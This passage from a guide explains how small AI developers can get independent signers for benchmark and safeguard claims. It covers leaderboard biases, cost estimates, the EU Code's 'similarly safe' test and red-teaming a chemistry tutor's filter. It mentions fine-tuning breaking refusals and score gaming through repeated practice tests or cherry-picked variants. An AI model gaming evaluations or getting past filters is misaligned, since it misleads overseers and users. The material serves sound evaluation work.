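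Epoch AI runs several benchmarks itself. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) says that Epoch evaluates "notable" models and lets anyone reuse the data, so a small developer can suggest its model but has no guarantee that Epoch will include it. Epoch's results are worth having because it doesn't simply repeat developers' claims. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs and suspected that different settings explained the gap. Donors help pay for this work, including Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

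Companies that host models for others can also distort a score. Epoch AI calls bugs and instability at these hosts the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. A developer with an open model should specify the host as well as the weights, or two honest evaluators could get different scores from the same weights.

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that supplied the questions for the double-blind test of Gemini, is the closest match for a claim about safeguards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which covers 12 kinds of hazard in English and French but not hazards that emerge only over a longer conversation. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the benchmark can test a model alone or a complete system with its filters. A developer could have both tested to see how much the filters contribute.

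MLCommons' *Technical Users* distinguishes between the official test and practice tests. A developer can publish only its official test results under the MLCommons name. The official test uses 12,000 secret prompts and a private scoring system. MLCommons takes enquiries through a form, and a developer should ask about the price before planning to use the test. One of the practice tests uses the same scoring system and closely approximates the official result, so a developer could keep adjusting its model until it was sure to pass. The developer should therefore disclose how many practice tests it ran.

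Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial and other professional tasks, would suit a developer that sells to those professions. Because Vals AI is a business, the developer should ask who pays for a listing and whether a client can withdraw a poor score.

### Institutes, universities and laboratories

Government institutes such as the UK's concentrate on the most capable models, so a small developer has little chance of getting their signature unless its model is unusually dangerous. Singapore has been more open to smaller companies. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, then set up a continuing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The tests examine a product in use, which is often what a small firm's customers care about. But the testing firms are commercial, so readers should check their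 ties to the developer, as they would for any other signer.

A university group can be a good signer for a single score. Academics have a professional interest in publishing what they find, and their income rarely depends on one small company. But a group may take months to start, assign the work to students who have never run an evaluation, or want a more interesting question than whether a reported score of 78% is correct. The developer should ask for a named supervisor and a finishing date.

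A developer that approaches an accredited laboratory should first ask for the laboratory's scope document, to check that the accreditation covers tests of language models and not just general software testing.

Small developers that use the same base model could also share the cost of one assessment of it. If it took 30 days at $1,500 a day, six firms would pay $7,500 each. The firms would all want a favorable result, so a neutral body should choose the signer.

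| Route | Who can use it | Cost to the developer | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, verified | Companies with over $10 million a month in revenue; exceptional open-source systems | No fee in its policy; up to $2,500 reimbursed | One run on its puzzles or games |
| Epoch AI | Models it considers notable | Donors help fund the work | A score on a benchmark Epoch runs |
| MLCommons, official test | Chat models and systems, by arrangement | On enquiry | Replies to secret prompts about listed hazards |
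| Vals AI | Models for professional work | On enquiry | A score on its tasks |
| Singapore's sandbox | Companies that use generative AI | Agreed with the testing firm | A product in use |
| University group | Anyone it agrees to work with | Negotiated | The agreed claim |
| Accredited laboratory | Anyone, for tests in its scope | By quotation | The listed test |
| Shared assessment | Firms with the same base model | A share of the fee | The base model only |

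### Unequal chances on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard looks like an easy substitute for a signer, since it has a large audience and charges nothing to enter. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that also ranks players in some sports. On the usual scale, if *A* and *B* are the ratings of two models, the first model's chance of winning a vote is:

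1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a model about a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 17 points gives it about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that large providers had several advantages over small ones. Some could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard's site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores, so their evidence shows only that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best score.

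The site also showed large providers' models more often. A single model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Each battle gives the provider a real user's prompt that it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

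Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64% of the 205. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the large providers and had entered its own models.

In the most direct experiment, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

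As Arena points out in its reply, the margins of error of these two scores overlap. Each is roughly 20 points either way, so the gap could easily be luck. But a provider that publishes the best of many variants benefits from luck. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

How much a provider gains in practice remains unclear. In one place, Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objects that the gain depends on the spread between variants, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. Arena is right that new votes erode the advantage, but a new model may get most of its publicity before they do. Arena also argues that private testing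 helps providers find models that really are better. This is a fair point about development, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores.

The dispute over open models' share is mostly about which models count as open. Arena puts the share at 40.9% and says the researchers' figure of about 9% left out models such as Llama. The researchers' figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%.

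Arena denies favouring anyone. It says that all providers may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. But permission to test many variants doesn't help a firm that has only one model to enter.

Some of the rules have since changed. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the site updated its policies after Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version that wrote longer, livelier answers than the public one. Under the Arena policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Providers may still test several variants privately.

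The October policy admits only "first-party foundation models", which seems to exclude a small firm's fine-tuned version of someone else's model. Even if a firm's model were admitted, it would receive a rank based on visitors' preferences, and nobody would vouch for a specific claim.

### When evidence about a base model carries over

A firm that builds on an open model could save most of the cost of evaluation by reusing any existing evaluations of the original, but fine-tuning changes a model in ways that are hard to predict. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples broke down its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened models' safeguards, though less.

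Evidence that a base model has a dangerous capability carries over to a fine-tuned version more readily than evidence that it lacks one. If the base model can write working malware, a signer should assume that the fine-tuned version can too, since a little more training might restore an ability that seems to have gone. But the firm may have taught the fine-tuned version to write malware even if the base model couldn't.

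| Evidence about the base model | Use for the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | Assume the same, unless a thorough new test shows otherwise |
| Its training data included the test questions | Still applies |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Reuse only if the new training data is unrelated and a short test of both models shows no gain |
| It refuses harmful requests | Test again |
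| It scores 70% on a benchmark | Test again |
| It is safe behind a particular filter | Test again with the firm's own filter and settings |

The short test in the third row might cost only $160, for running 200 questions through both models at $0.40 per question for each model. The firm should also repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, such as web search, because a model that couldn't complete a dangerous task from memory might manage it by looking up information.

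The EU's Code of Practice has a more formal version of this comparison, which a firm can use even if the Code doesn't apply to it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The company must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company must also know of no difference in the model or its safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

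The reference model must itself have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company also needs enough information about it. For another company's model, that means everything necessary for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading the weights is not enough if the original developer won't describe the model's training and safeguards. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

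A tutoring model fine-tuned on chemistry could easily fail this comparison on chemical weapons, because its chemistry scores should rise. It might still pass on cyberattacks, in which case the firm could reuse the base model's cyberattack results and pay for new tests only in chemistry.

### What the European Code offers small firms

Most small firms don't need the Code's relief, because its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The European Commission says the chapter concerns a small number of providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15. They also warned that the EU's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the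 original, which few small firms come close to doing.

The Code says that simplified ways of complying should be possible for small and medium-sized companies that do train such a model, and it mentions exemptions from some reporting duties. These companies may also ask the EU's AI Office for help with arranging outside evaluation. The Office "may provide support or resources", but the Code doesn't promise money or an evaluator. Small companies still need outside evaluation unless they qualify for one of the two exceptions open to every developer, which cover similarly safe models and failed searches for an evaluator.

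Other provisions help small firms, though they weren't written specifically for them. A company needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment of the same model that still hold. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt from the Code's security commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the documentation rules don't cover free, open-source models without systemic risk. METR (2025) has put a safety framework template in the public domain. It includes a section on similarly safe models, so a firm could use it to set out its comparison without paying a consultant to design a template.

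### One score and one safeguard claim

Suppose a 30-person firm has fine-tuned an open model to tutor pupils in chemistry. It runs the tutor on its own servers, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Schools have asked for outside confirmation of the firm's advertised claims that the tutor gets 80% of exam problems right and is safe for pupils.

The firm has 500 exam problems and wants the signer to run each one five times. At $0.40 a run, that costs $1,000. The signer needs about ten days: one to agree on the claims, one to check the model and harness, three to run the problems and check the grading, four to attack the filter and judge the replies, and one to write the statement. Evaluators seldom publish their rates, so the $1,500 a day used here is an assumption.

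| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | 500 × 5 × $0.40 | $1,000 |
| Problems with altered numbers | 100 × $0.40 | $40 |
| Attacks with the filter on and off | 300 × 2 × $0.40 | $240 |
| Signer's time | 10 days × $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $16,280 |

The total would be $11,280 at $1,000 a day and $26,280 at $2,500 a day. The signer's time is over 90% of the cost at the middle rate, so cutting the five runs to one would save only $800, while dropping the safeguard claim would save $6,240. If the firm can't afford to have both claims checked properly, it should have one checked properly.

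The signer can test for contamination inexpensively by changing the quantities in 100 calculation problems. If the tutor does much worse on the altered problems than on the originals, its original score partly reflects recall.

The signer should run the exam problems itself, using weights the firm supplies, and run some of the same problems on the live service to check that pupils get the same model. The safeguard test also requires the live service, because the filter isn't part of the weights, and a version with the filter off for comparison. If 90 of the 300 attacks produce dangerous instructions without the filter and none do with it, the filter is stopping those attacks. If none succeed either way, the signer learns little about the filter.

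If the tutor averages 78% over the five runs and none of the attacks gets past the filter, the signer can support narrower claims than the firm advertised.

| What the firm advertised | What the signer can sign | What it must disclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor gets 80% of exam problems right | The version of 2 November averaged 78% over five runs of 500 named problems | Other subjects and later versions; whether pupils learn more |
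| The tutor is safe for pupils | None of 300 single-message attacks in English, covering five named kinds of dangerous request, got past the filter | Longer conversations, other languages, new kinds of attack, and anyone running the weights without the filter |

Even with five runs, the 78% has a margin of error of up to about 3.6 points either way. For the filter, the statement should report both that none of the 300 independent attacks succeeded and that the resulting upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

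The firm should publish the problems, the grading rules, the harness and a score for every problem. It should also publish the fine-tuned weights if it can, but it must weigh this against the safeguard claim. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the tutor without its filter, so 90 successful attacks would be a good reason to show them only to signers. The attack prompts should stay private for the same reason. The signer can publish the five categories and a few harmless examples.

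### How to avoid shopping for a lenient signer

A developer can shop for a lenient signer without meaning to. It might ask three evaluators for quotes and hire the one that seems more "realistic" about the filter. Even when signers are careful, trying several of them raises the chance that one will sign a wrong result. If three signers were each as good as the stronger one in the earlier example, a developer with a wrong result would have about a 37% chance of getting at least one signature.

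The firm can prevent this by settling as much as possible before anyone sees a result. It publishes the two claims, the exact model version and the test plan, all with a date. It then pays the $16,280 to a university department, which runs the small lottery described earlier among candidates who have all agreed to the same publication terms.

Before the draw, the firm may ask candidates about their methods, ties and experience, but not whether they expect the tutor to pass. The firm should be suspicious of a very low price. A signer that offers to do everything for $4,000 has less than two days' pay left after computing costs, and underpaid auditors in Gujarat often reported false pollution readings. The published plan should also name anyone who has already tested the model, including benchmark operators and signers who declined.

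If the signer finds a fault, the firm can fix it and ask for another test. Suppose three of the 300 attacks had got past the filter. The firm could block just those three prompts in an afternoon without fixing the underlying weakness, so the signer has to write 300 new attacks. With three more days' work and $120 of computing, the retest would cost $4,620. The final statement should report both rounds, their dates and what the firm changed in between. The same signer should do the retest unless it has a conflict of interest or can't continue. In that case, the firm should announce that it has changed signers and explain why.
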